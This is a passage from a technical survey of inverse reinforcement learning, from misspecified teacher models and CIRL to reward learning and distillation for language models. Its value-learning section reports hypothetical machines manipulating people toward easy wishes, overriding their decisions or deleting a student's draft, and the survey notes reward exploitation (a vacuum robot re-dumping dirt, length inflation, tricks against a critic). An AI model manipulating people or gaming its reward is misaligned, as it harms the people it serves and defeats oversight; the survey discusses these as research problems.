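A wrong σ is harmless because it only rescales the reward. The condition in the second row is more generous because the Boltzmann formula gives the highest Q-value to the action the teacher takes most often. The learner will therefore identify the best actions correctly if the teacher takes them most often, however its mistakes are distributed. The gym teacher doesn't meet this condition because its most common choice after buying a membership is wrong.

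Under any of these models, even a small error in the discount factor or the transitions can lead the learner to infer a badly wrong reward. Suppose the learner assumes a discount of 0.8, but the teacher's is 0.9. In the three-state world, the plain reward for being in goal and the version shaped with a potential of 100 in the ditch produce the same behavior at 0.9, but not at 0.8. The learner would infer the same reward from a teacher with either one, so it must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

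Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and no guarantee below 0.5 is possible. Rewards that far apart are almost unrelated. This is a worst case, and the shaped reward is peculiar. Still, researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and few would expect that choice to determine what the teacher appears to want.

Skalse and Abate also study small perturbations, where the teacher's policy is always close to what the model predicts. For any model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, a small error in the policy can produce the largest possible error in the inferred reward. With σ = 1, a teacher that gains 0.01 per step in goal goes forward from start 50.4 percent of the time, and one that loses 0.01 per step there goes forward 49.8 percent of the time. Their rewards are opposite, but telling them apart would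 take tens of thousands of recorded choices.

This result is less worrying than the one about discounting because the proof relies on rewards close to zero, which Skalse and Abate consider unlikely in practice. They suggest excluding rewards below a minimum size.

### Teachers whose preferences change over time

Experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, as the gym teacher does. In the 2025 paper, Skalse and Abate consider what a learner could infer if it knew exactly how the teacher discounts.

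Exponential discounting, with weights γᵗ, is the only kind under which a plan that looks best now will still look best later. With any other kind, "optimal" can mean several things. A resolute teacher sticks to its original plan, so it buys a gym membership and exercises. A naive teacher replans at every step without expecting to change its mind, so it buys the membership but doesn't exercise. A sophisticated teacher foresees that it won't exercise, so it doesn't buy the membership.

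Even a learner that knows which kind of teacher it is watching can't always tell what the teacher wants. Take a naive teacher that adds Boltzmann noise with σ = 1, and compare two possible rewards:

| Reward for | Buying | Exercising | Enjoying the benefits | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher that wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| A teacher that likes buying memberships | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

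Under either reward, buying looks 1 unit better than going home, but after buying, exercising looks 1 unit worse than going home. Both teachers therefore buy 73 percent of the time and, having bought, go home 73 percent of the time. A learner designed to help by planning consistently, with a discount of 0.9, should exercise for the first teacher and go home for the second, but it can't tell from the recordings which teacher produced them.

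Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in nearly every environment where runs end after a limited number of steps. For any reward the teacher has, another reward produces the same behavior but has different best policies under exponential discounting, unless the teacher's discount for the first step equals the learner's γ. For the gym teacher, γ would have to be 0.5. A learner that knows the teacher's bias can therefore predict the teacher but may not be able to correct the teacher's mistakes.

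### Experiments with biased teachers

These theorems describe the worst case, whereas Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured what happens on average. They simulated the teachers, because nobody knows a real person's reward well enough to check a learner's answer against it. They created each bias by changing one part of Bellman's equation. For example, an optimistic teacher overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a short-sighted teacher plans only a few steps ahead.

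In one test, the learner watched up to 30 steps in random worlds with ten states and computed an exact probability for each of 64 candidate rewards. When it treated biased teachers as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were far worse than with the correct model, and it could do worse than a learner that ignored the demonstrations. In a grid world, for example, a teacher that sees only four steps ahead heads for a small reward nearby because it doesn't notice a larger one farther away. The learner takes this as evidence that the distant reward can't be much larger.

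A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still did better than one that assumed a Boltzmann teacher. A learner also did better when it modeled a teacher with a short planning horizon as one that discounted steeply, or the reverse. These results are more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's worst cases, but the experiments covered far fewer rewards and environments.

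Chan and colleagues also found that a biased teacher can reveal more than a rational one if the learner models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a teacher that planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever weight its reward gave to speed, so the learner typically gave the true reward a probability of about 25 percent, no better than a guess. A teacher that planned only three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake when its reward gave speed a high weight and merged otherwise, and the learner then gave the true reward a probability of about 50 percent.

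In the random worlds, every bias but one was more informative than perfect rationality for at least one of its settings. The exception was based on prospect theory, in which losses can count for more than gains. But Chan and colleagues chose the best setting for each bias after trying several, so this shows only that biases can be informative. The learner also needs a precise model of the bias to benefit from it.

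### Learning the bias, ranking the runs, bounding the error

Modeling a bias correctly matters so much that the learner might do better to learn the model from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network that maps an environment and a reward to a policy. They assumed that the teacher plans the same way across similar tasks. This assumption alone doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because a teacher that always minimizes the negative of its reward is also consistent across tasks, so they added one of two further assumptions.

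In one version, the learner already knows the teacher's reward for some tasks. It trains the network on those tasks until the network predicts the teacher's behavior. For each new task, it then holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward until the network's predictions match what the teacher does. In the other version, the learner knows no rewards but assumes that the teacher is close to optimal. It learns the network and the rewards together, and keeps the network close to an optimal planner.

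Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the network was a poor planner, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the teacher did better. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, learners will need to combine data with what psychologists know about human biases. Better neural planners would weaken that conclusion, but the learner would still need one of the extra assumptions.

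Another approach is to ask someone to rank the recordings. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX, which looks for a reward that explains the ranking instead of one that makes the recordings look optimal. If R(τ) is the total inferred reward of run τ, the model's probability that run j ranks above run i is

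exp(R(τⱼ)) / (exp(R(τᵢ)) + exp(R(τⱼ)))

T-REX trains a neural network to make the actual rankings as probable as possible. This step needs no actions or transitions. A reward of zero everywhere gives either run in a pair an even chance of ranking higher, so even one strict ranking is evidence against it.

Suppose three poor runs in the three-state world spend one, two and three steps in goal, and someone ranks the runs with more steps in goal higher. A reward for being in goal explains the ranking. The best policy for that reward goes to goal and stays there, which none of the runs did. Syed and Schapire's learner could also beat its teacher, but it had to be told whether each feature was good or bad, which T-REX infers from the rankings.

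On simulated running tasks and Atari games, T-REX often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. It tolerated a good deal of noise in the rankings, and it also worked without given rankings by assuming that a beginner's later runs were better than its earlier ones. In the running tasks, the demonstrations came from a partly trained program and were ranked by the true reward, so the rankings were more reliable than a person's would be. The method also assumes that whatever separates bad runs from mediocre ones will separate mediocre runs from excellent ones. T-REX can't help with the gym teacher if no recording includes any exercise.

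Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, published in May 2026, use a different kind of extra information. Each teacher k comes with a declared bound εₖ on how far it falls short of the best possible return. A reward r stays in the feasible set if it respects every bound:

(best return under r) − (teacher k's return under r) ≤ εₖ for every k

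With an optimal teacher and a bound of zero, this is the ordinary feasible reward set. Adding a teacher can shrink the set but never enlarge it. If the bounds are valid, the set approaches the one an optimal teacher would give when some mixture of the teachers is close to optimal and the bounds are small, or when the teachers are all poor but cover enough different situations that every badly wrong reward violates at least one teacher's bound.

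Kim and colleagues tested the second case on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. Each teacher knew how to use just one portal and acted as if the others didn't exist. They measured how far the truly optimal behavior fell short under the inferred reward. As the number of teachers grew from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy. Maximum entropy gives high rewards to frequent behavior, and at any one portal, 19 of the 20 teachers did the wrong thing. Their method also did better in a similar test with a small language model, where each teacher knew one of five arithmetic tools.

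The result depends heavily on the bounds. A bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward, while an accurate bound for a very bad teacher excludes few rewards. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the bounds when they are unknown, but this weakens the guarantee. A constant reward also satisfies every bound. To avoid choosing it, their method picks the reward under which the teachers outperform a known bad policy by the largest average margin.

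### Teachers who know they are being watched

A person may also act suboptimally on purpose, to teach. In the three-state world, a helpful teacher might step into the ditch to show how to climb out. This gives a behavioral cloner an example it would otherwise lack, but a learner that assumes strict optimality would infer that the ditch is as good as the goal.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models teaching as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so teaching and learning don't have to be added as separate goals.

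In their example, the teacher first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the learner watches. The learner then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the learner initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. A teacher that ignores the learner makes two paperclips whenever θ is above 0.5.

Suppose θ is 0.51. Two paperclips are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so the ordinary optimal choice is two paperclips. If the teacher makes them, the learner estimates θ at 0.75, the middle of the range from 0.5 to 1, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9. If the teacher makes one of each instead, the learner makes 50 of each, worth 50. This loses 0.02 on the teacher's items but gains 4.1 on the learner's. In the best joint strategy, the teacher makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

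In a navigation test on a grid, an optimal teacher went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the learner found out little about the rest of the map. A teacher that chose its path to be informative also visited other high-reward areas. Across 500 random rewards, the learner performed better after the informative demonstrations, even though it used ordinary maximum entropy inverse RL and didn't know that the teacher was teaching. It did best when it expected a moderate amount of noise in the teacher's behavior. When it expected near-perfect behavior, many rewards predicted the same path, and the teacher had no way to signal which was right.

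Solving the full game is difficult. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, the person still taught, and the robot did better by interpreting the behavior as teaching. These solutions assume that the person and the robot have coordinated their strategies in advance, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a person to follow such a strategy. If the person isn't teaching, a robot that interprets the behavior as teaching could be as mistaken as one that fails to recognize real teaching.

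### Inferring human values from behavior

Some researchers hope to use inverse RL to learn what people value in general, so that machines can act on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, co-written by Stuart Russell, who named inverse RL, argues for this. People are bad at stating objectives. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that instead of having a fixed purpose, a machine should always aim to maximize the person's reward, while starting out uncertain about what that reward is. It would learn from what people do, including their attempts to teach it, without adopting their desires as its own. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should help that person get coffee, not want coffee itself.

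Shah and colleagues cite Paul Christiano (2015) and Armstrong and Mindermann for the objection that even unlimited data can't identify the true reward without assumptions about how the teacher plans. Any behavior can reflect either what the teacher wants or a bias in its planning. A machine that predicted people perfectly would therefore still need some standard for what counts as a mistake.

Shah and colleagues also cite Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans (2017) on the danger of choosing the wrong standard, which can lead to arbitrarily bad results. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline despite several late nights. A machine that attributes this behavior to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft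 so that the student can write it again.

Russell's proposal partly addresses this, because a machine that is unsure of the reward, unlike one with a fixed objective, has a reason to ask questions and watch for corrections. But uncertainty protects the machine only if the possibilities it considers include the true explanation of the teacher's behavior. Suppose the learner at the gym started out unsure of the teacher's reward but assumed Boltzmann noise. Each unused membership would then make it more certain that the teacher dislikes exercise.

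Armstrong and Mindermann point out a further problem for machines that can influence the people they learn from. If a machine gives a small probability to the idea that people's behavior after it manipulates them shows what they really want, it may gain by steering them toward wishes that are very easy to satisfy. Even a machine that knew a person's true reward could increase it by taking decisions away from that person if they make mistakes. The loss of control lowers the reward only if the reward includes the person's wish to decide.

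How serious these objections are depends on what the inferred reward is for. If a robot learns to fold laundry, people can check the folding, and a wrong reward that produces good folding does no harm. Nobody has a comparable check for a general account of human values, which a machine would have to apply in situations no teacher has faced. Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few minimal assumptions about planners and rewards will let a learner infer the rest from data. Skalse and Abate's results suggest that those assumptions would have to be quite exact, at least about how people weigh the present against the future.

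## Language models trained on demonstrations

Developers also use demonstrations to train language models. The demonstrations are written answers to prompts, and the teacher is whoever wrote them, either a person or another model. Writing fits the definition of an MDP if the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

- The state is the prompt plus everything written so far.
- The action is the next token. The language model Llama 3 chooses from about 128,000.
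- The transition adds that token to the end of the text.

The learner therefore knows the transitions exactly, and they involve no chance. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, add that this environment is a tree, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The learner can't use its knowledge of the transitions to plan a way back to states the teacher had shown, as it could in other environments, because a wrong token stays in the text. The model can write a correction, but the demonstrations may contain no text with that mistake.

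Supervised fine-tuning is behavioral cloning in this MDP. Given the prompt "Where is the capital of the US?" and the written answer "Washington, DC", it adjusts the model to make each token of the answer more probable after the text before it. As Zeng and colleagues point out, this is the same as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's distribution over answers to the learner's:

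KL(π_T ‖ π) = Σ π_T(y | x) log(π_T(y | x)/π(y | x))

The sum runs over all answers y to a prompt x. Researchers have pursued the other two goals with the same kind of data: inferring a reward, and using a reward to get a better policy.

### Fine-tuning as inverse RL

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, show that fine-tuning already solves an inverse RL problem. They start from the objective of IQ-Learn, which searches for a soft Q-function, and leave out discounting and the penalty on large rewards. With σ = 1, the reward implied by Q is r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), where s′ is the text after adding token a. For an answer of H tokens, the objective is

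Σₜ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀)

averaged over the teacher's answers. Four steps turn this into the fine-tuning objective:

1. By the Boltzmann formula, log π(aₜ | sₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ).
2. Each term in the sum is therefore log π(aₜ | sₜ) + V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁).
3. Adding up the terms cancels the values in between and leaves Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + V(s₀) − V(s_H). The value at the end of the text, V(s_H), is 0.
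4. Subtracting V(s₀) leaves Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ), the log probability that fine-tuning maximizes.

This is a case of the earlier result that maximum likelihood and min-max inverse RL agree when transitions are deterministic. The first step also gives

log π(aₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

so a token's log probability is its reward plus potential shaping. A developer can read a reward for every token directly off a fine-tuned model.

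The identity holds for any policy, whatever the training data, so it does not establish what the writers wanted. Summed over a whole answer, the reward equals the answer's log probability plus V(s₀), which is the same for all answers to a prompt. The reward therefore ranks answers by how likely the model is to write them. Suppose 80 percent of writers answer a question with a popular misconception and 20 percent answer it correctly. The misconception then gets a total reward log 4, or about 1.39, higher than the correct answer's, whether the writers were mistaken or meant to mislead. Treating this reward as the writers' aim requires assuming that they were Boltzmann-rational.

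The reward also needs changing before it can improve a model. Maximizing it with the matching entropy bonus gives back the fine-tuned model. Without the bonus, it favors short answers, because no log probability is above zero. If every token has a probability of 50 percent, an answer of 10 tokens scores −6.9 and one of 100 tokens scores −69. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

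r̂(s, a) = log π(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

An answer now scores well if the second half of training made it much more likely. The new reward can change the ranking of complete answers, which potential shaping cannot do, so the identity alone doesn't justify it.

They tested it on 100,000 prompts and answers from Open-Orca, a dataset that includes many answers written by language models. After fine-tuning four base models on these, they continued with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. GPT-4o then compared the results with the fine-tuned models. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the new models won this often:

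| Base model | With the halfway copy subtracted | With log probabilities alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 46.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 44.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 50.6% |

Two other benchmarks gave similar results. The gain depended on comparing two stages of training. Using the log probabilities alone, which the identity does justify, brought almost no improvement and usually made the model worse.

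The new reward can still locate errors. In one example, a worker earns 1.2 times the regular rate for overtime, but the researchers changed the answer to use 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens barely changed.

### A critic in place of a verifier

Many demonstrations contain only the teacher's finished work, such as a puzzle solution without the failed attempts or a poem without its drafts. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but these demonstrations don't show what that reasoning should be. To clone only the answers, a learner would have to sum the probability of each answer over every possible line of reasoning, which is impractical.

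Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, learn a reward for the answer and let reinforcement learning find the reasoning. Their method, RARO, is a form of adversarial imitation in which one language model plays both sides:

1. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. As the critic, it sees this answer next to the teacher's answer to the same question. It reasons about the two, then picks the one it takes to be the teacher's or declares a tie.
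3. The critic earns 1 for picking the teacher's answer. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer instead. In a tie on the math tasks, the critic earns 0.55 and the policy 0.6.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles, and the process repeats.

The tie option addresses a weakness of GAIL, whose classifier can do no better than chance once the learner matches the teacher. Choosing at random between two equally good answers earns RARO's critic 0.5 on average, so it earns more by declaring a tie whenever its confidence is below 55 percent. Half of the critic's comparisons use answers from earlier rounds. Without them, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, much as Christiano had warned about classifiers trained only against the latest policy.

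The experiments used Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the learner had to combine four numbers to make 24, and the demonstrations were solutions from GPT-5. For DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 math problems, the demonstrations were only the final answers. The third task used about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt to fit each one. GPT-5 also judged how often the learner's poem was better than the original.

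| Task and model size | Best alternative without a verifier | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry win rate, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | Not possible |

RARO's gains over the best alternatives were 13.7, 8.2 and 19.1 percentage points. Training with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct, was still better on both math tasks, by 3.3 points on Countdown and 8.7 on DeepMath. The math tasks suit the critic because it is given a correct answer alongside the learner's and can often judge the learner's by checking whether the two agree. The poems are a better test of learning without a verifier, although the result depends on GPT-5's judgments of the poems.

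RARO also taught the model to use its reasoning. On Countdown, the fine-tuned model scored 40.7 percent regardless of how much text it was allowed to write. The RARO model's score rose from 33.1 percent with 256 tokens to 61.3 percent with 4,096. It used the extra tokens to try combinations and reject those that failed, though none of the demonstrations included this kind of search.

RARO needed more training steps than reinforcement learning with a verifier, and each step took 15 to 32 percent longer. On the poetry task, the rewards oscillated during training. The critic may prefer very different answers at different stages of training. It explains its choices in writing, but Cai and colleagues could not extract a stable standard from these explanations, so RARO produces a good policy without a clear account of what makes an answer good.

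Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used demonstrations that include the reasoning. A critic trained to treat all the teacher's text as good and all the learner's as bad may learn to recognize style. To prevent this, they also counted the learner's text as good if it reached the teacher's answer, and they added errors to some of the teacher's text and counted it as bad. The resulting reward identified the faulty reasoning step with up to 86.1 percent accuracy. Using it to choose among 16 attempts raised the share of correct answers by up to 17.4 percentage points.

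Training on the learned reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, counting the best of three versions of the reward in each case. The version that scored only the end of the text usually worked best. With Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school math, it reached 85.8 percent, compared with 70.1 percent for fine-tuning and 38.4 percent for a version that scored every token. A detailed reward can therefore be useful for finding errors even if optimizing it gives poor results.

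### A reward with readable features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, return to rewards built from chosen features, as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Their method, PARED, describes each answer with eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the shares of several topics, and the length. A simple classifier learns to tell the teacher's answers from the learner's using these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is log D, where D is the classifier's estimated probability that the teacher wrote the answer. The classifier's coefficients show what raises the reward.

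In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own classifier, and a single model with 3 billion parameters learned to write for both. Another language model compared its answers with those of the original model:

| Training | Win rate, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% |
| PARED | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximizing helpfulness and harmlessness | 73.8% |
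| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

PARED worked best after fine-tuning. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED alone beat fine-tuning, by 64.6 to 57.9 percent. Maximizing the average of the two scores made the fine-tuned model worse, so the demonstrations contributed something that the scores alone did not. With Gemma 3-4B, however, maximizing the scores after fine-tuning won 75.9 percent of comparisons, while PARED after fine-tuning won 61.8 percent.

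The readable coefficients also showed that the classifier gave longer answers a higher reward when Wiliński and colleagues trained it once and then kept it fixed. The fine-tuned model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the teacher's averaged 532. By the end, the classifier scored a random answer from the teacher above a random answer from the fine-tuned model only 7.6 percent of the time. The win rate was 58.1 percent.

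Retraining the classifier on the model's latest answers kept their length near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8 percent in the table. A fixed classifier without length among its features worked almost as well, at 83.7 percent.

The failure also shows that such a reward is easy to misread. Its coefficients describe what separates the teacher's answers from the learner's at one stage of training, and they can shift each time the classifier is refitted. The coefficient on length was positive because length, together with the other features, helped the classifier tell the teacher's answers from the learner's first samples, not because the teacher wanted long answers. Similarly, a coefficient near zero for harmlessness could mean that the learner was already as harmless as the teacher.

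### On-policy distillation

If the teacher is a language model, the learner can query it about any text. Training one model to imitate another is called distillation, and papers on it call the learner the "student". The simplest version fine-tunes the student on text the teacher wrote. As Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* points out, the student then doesn't train in the contexts its own output leads to, which is the usual drawback of cloning.

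On-policy distillation applies the idea behind DAgger to text:

1. The learner writes an answer.
2. The teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token, based on the text before it.
3. Each token earns a reward of log π_T(a | s) − log π(a | s).
4. The learner changes its policy to earn more, and returns to step 1.

If the learner gives a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher gives it 1 percent, the reward is log(0.01/0.5), or about −3.9. The learner gets a reward like this for every token, whereas a verifier gives one score for a whole answer.

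Maximizing this reward minimizes KL(π ‖ π_T), called the reverse KL divergence because fine-tuning minimizes KL(π_T ‖ π). The order matters when the learner can't represent everything the teacher does. Suppose the teacher gives two good answers equally often, and the learner always gives the first. The reverse divergence is log 2 (about 0.69), but the fine-tuning divergence is infinite because the learner never gives the second answer. Fine-tuning therefore trains a small model to spread its probability over everything the teacher might write, while minimizing the reverse divergence lets the model learn to produce fewer kinds of answers well.

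McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports the best-known result, that the lab's method matched the results of reinforcement learning with roughly a tenth of the computation. It also reports that a model reached 70 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The method requires a stronger model as a teacher, so it is a low-compute way to copy an ability that another model already has.

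Distillation can fail even when the teacher is stronger than the student. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, also from ICML 2026, the two models must have compatible patterns of thinking, and the teacher must have abilities that are new to the student. A teacher can score higher than the student on tests without having any such abilities.

### How much data distillation needs

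The case for on-policy distillation rests on the idea that a learner should train on its own text. In October 2026, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, proved that the teacher's text can be just as useful, even for minimizing the reverse divergence. They consider a learner that picks from a finite class Π, which may not contain the teacher's policy. With n runs, the guarantee has the form

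KL(learner ‖ teacher) ≤ C₁ × (lowest KL in the class) + C₂ × log(|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here KL compares the distributions of whole runs. If the teacher reveals its full set of probabilities at every step, the best possible C₁ and C₂ are both of order B, whoever produced the runs. B is roughly the largest divergence that a run can build up without being a negligible exception. It can grow with the length of the text, so the bound is not independent of the horizon.

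The source of the runs matters if the teacher provides only the probability of the chosen token. The teacher's runs still give a comparable guarantee, under a stronger assumption. With the learner's runs, C₂ can be larger by a factor of order m/log m, where m can be as large as the number of actions if the policy class and the allowed divergence are large enough. The teacher's text shows which tokens it tends to choose, but a low teacher probability for the learner's token doesn't show which of the thousands of others the teacher would have chosen. Thinking Machines Lab's method uses this limited feedback.

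Liu and colleagues also show that common ways of training on the learner's own runs can settle on the wrong policy. Suppose the teacher opens an answer with a rare phrase 0.1 percent of the time, and the class contains two policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening with the rare phrase | 0.1% | 50% |
| Divergence from the choice of opening | 0 | 2.8 |
| Divergence after the rare phrase | 20 | 0 |
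| Average divergence on its own runs | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| Average divergence on policy B's runs | 10 | 2.8 |

Policy A is far better. But if training starts with policy B, half of the runs open with the rare phrase, and policy A looks worse on them. The learner keeps policy B and collects more of the same runs, so it never switches to policy A.

The learner can correct this by giving less weight to texts that a candidate policy would rarely write. For policy A, each text with the rare phrase gets a weight of 0.1/50, or 0.002, which brings A's average divergence back to 0.02. The learner can compute these weights from the two policies because the transition probabilities cancel. The full method also limits how much any one text can count, and it achieves the best possible guarantee when the learner can see all the teacher's probabilities.

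### Why distilled agents run out of turns

An agent is a language model that acts in an environment, such as an online shop, and reads the result of each action. The environment's replies become part of the text along with the learner's own tokens, so the learner no longer knows the transitions in advance.

Distilled agents often fail on long tasks. The usual explanation is that the student's mistakes compound, leading it into situations where the teacher's scores are no longer reliable. Zhao and Yu (October 2026) tested this explanation in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, using text environments for household tasks (ALFWorld), shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld). They identified the situations late in an untrained student's runs where its choices differed most from the teacher's, and let the teacher take over from each one eight times.

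The teacher finished 44.2, 10.2 and 27.5 percent of these runs in the three environments, compared with 39.9, 6.1 and 18.6 percent for the student. The teacher could therefore still help from the point the student had reached. But the differences are modest, and the teacher still failed about 90 percent of the runs in the shop, so compounding error may remain part of the explanation.

Zhao and Yu blame the way the teacher scores. It judges each token without seeing how the run ends, and one more search or one more look around always seems reasonable. When they showed the teacher one of its own successful takeovers, it lowered the probability of the student's hedging and searching words by 6 to 17 percent, and that of its other words by only 4 to 5 percent. They then trained a copy of the teacher to give these better-informed scores without seeing the takeover, and used the copy for ordinary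 distillation. The success rates for a student with 4 billion parameters and a teacher with 9 billion were:

| Environment | Teacher | Student before training | After ordinary distillation | With the retrained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 63.1% | 43.4% | 65.8% | 81.9% |
| WebShop | 33.5% | 33.7% | 34.6% | 55.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 32.0% | 28.0% | 34.6% | 47.8% |

Students of the retrained teacher also ran out of turns about half as often. Across all models tested, this method beat the best of three recent alternatives by an average of 12.8 points.

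The table also suggests a simpler explanation for the original failure, which is that the student copied a teacher that wastes time, as behavioral cloning would. Ordinary distillation brought the student up to its teacher's level or slightly above, but the teacher ran out of turns in 36 to 57 percent of runs, about as often as the distilled student. The teacher's takeovers come from the same probabilities that it uses as scores, so a student that matched the scores perfectly would finish only as often as the takeovers do.

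On this account, the improvement comes from selecting the teacher's better runs. The method keeps a situation only if enough takeovers appear to succeed, then uses the shortest of the apparently successful ones. In a control experiment that supports this account, fine-tuning the teacher on the selected takeovers before distillation raised the student's success to 76.8, 46.7 and 41.0 percent. This was more than half of the full gain in every environment except ScienceWorld, where it was just under half.

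The selection doesn't need the task's true reward. Selecting by agreement among the takeovers or by another language model's verdict still beat ordinary distillation in all three environments. But both add a judgment about which runs succeeded that isn't in the teacher's token scores. The method also needs up to 19,200 takeovers for each combination of teacher, student and environment, and an environment that can return to an earlier state.
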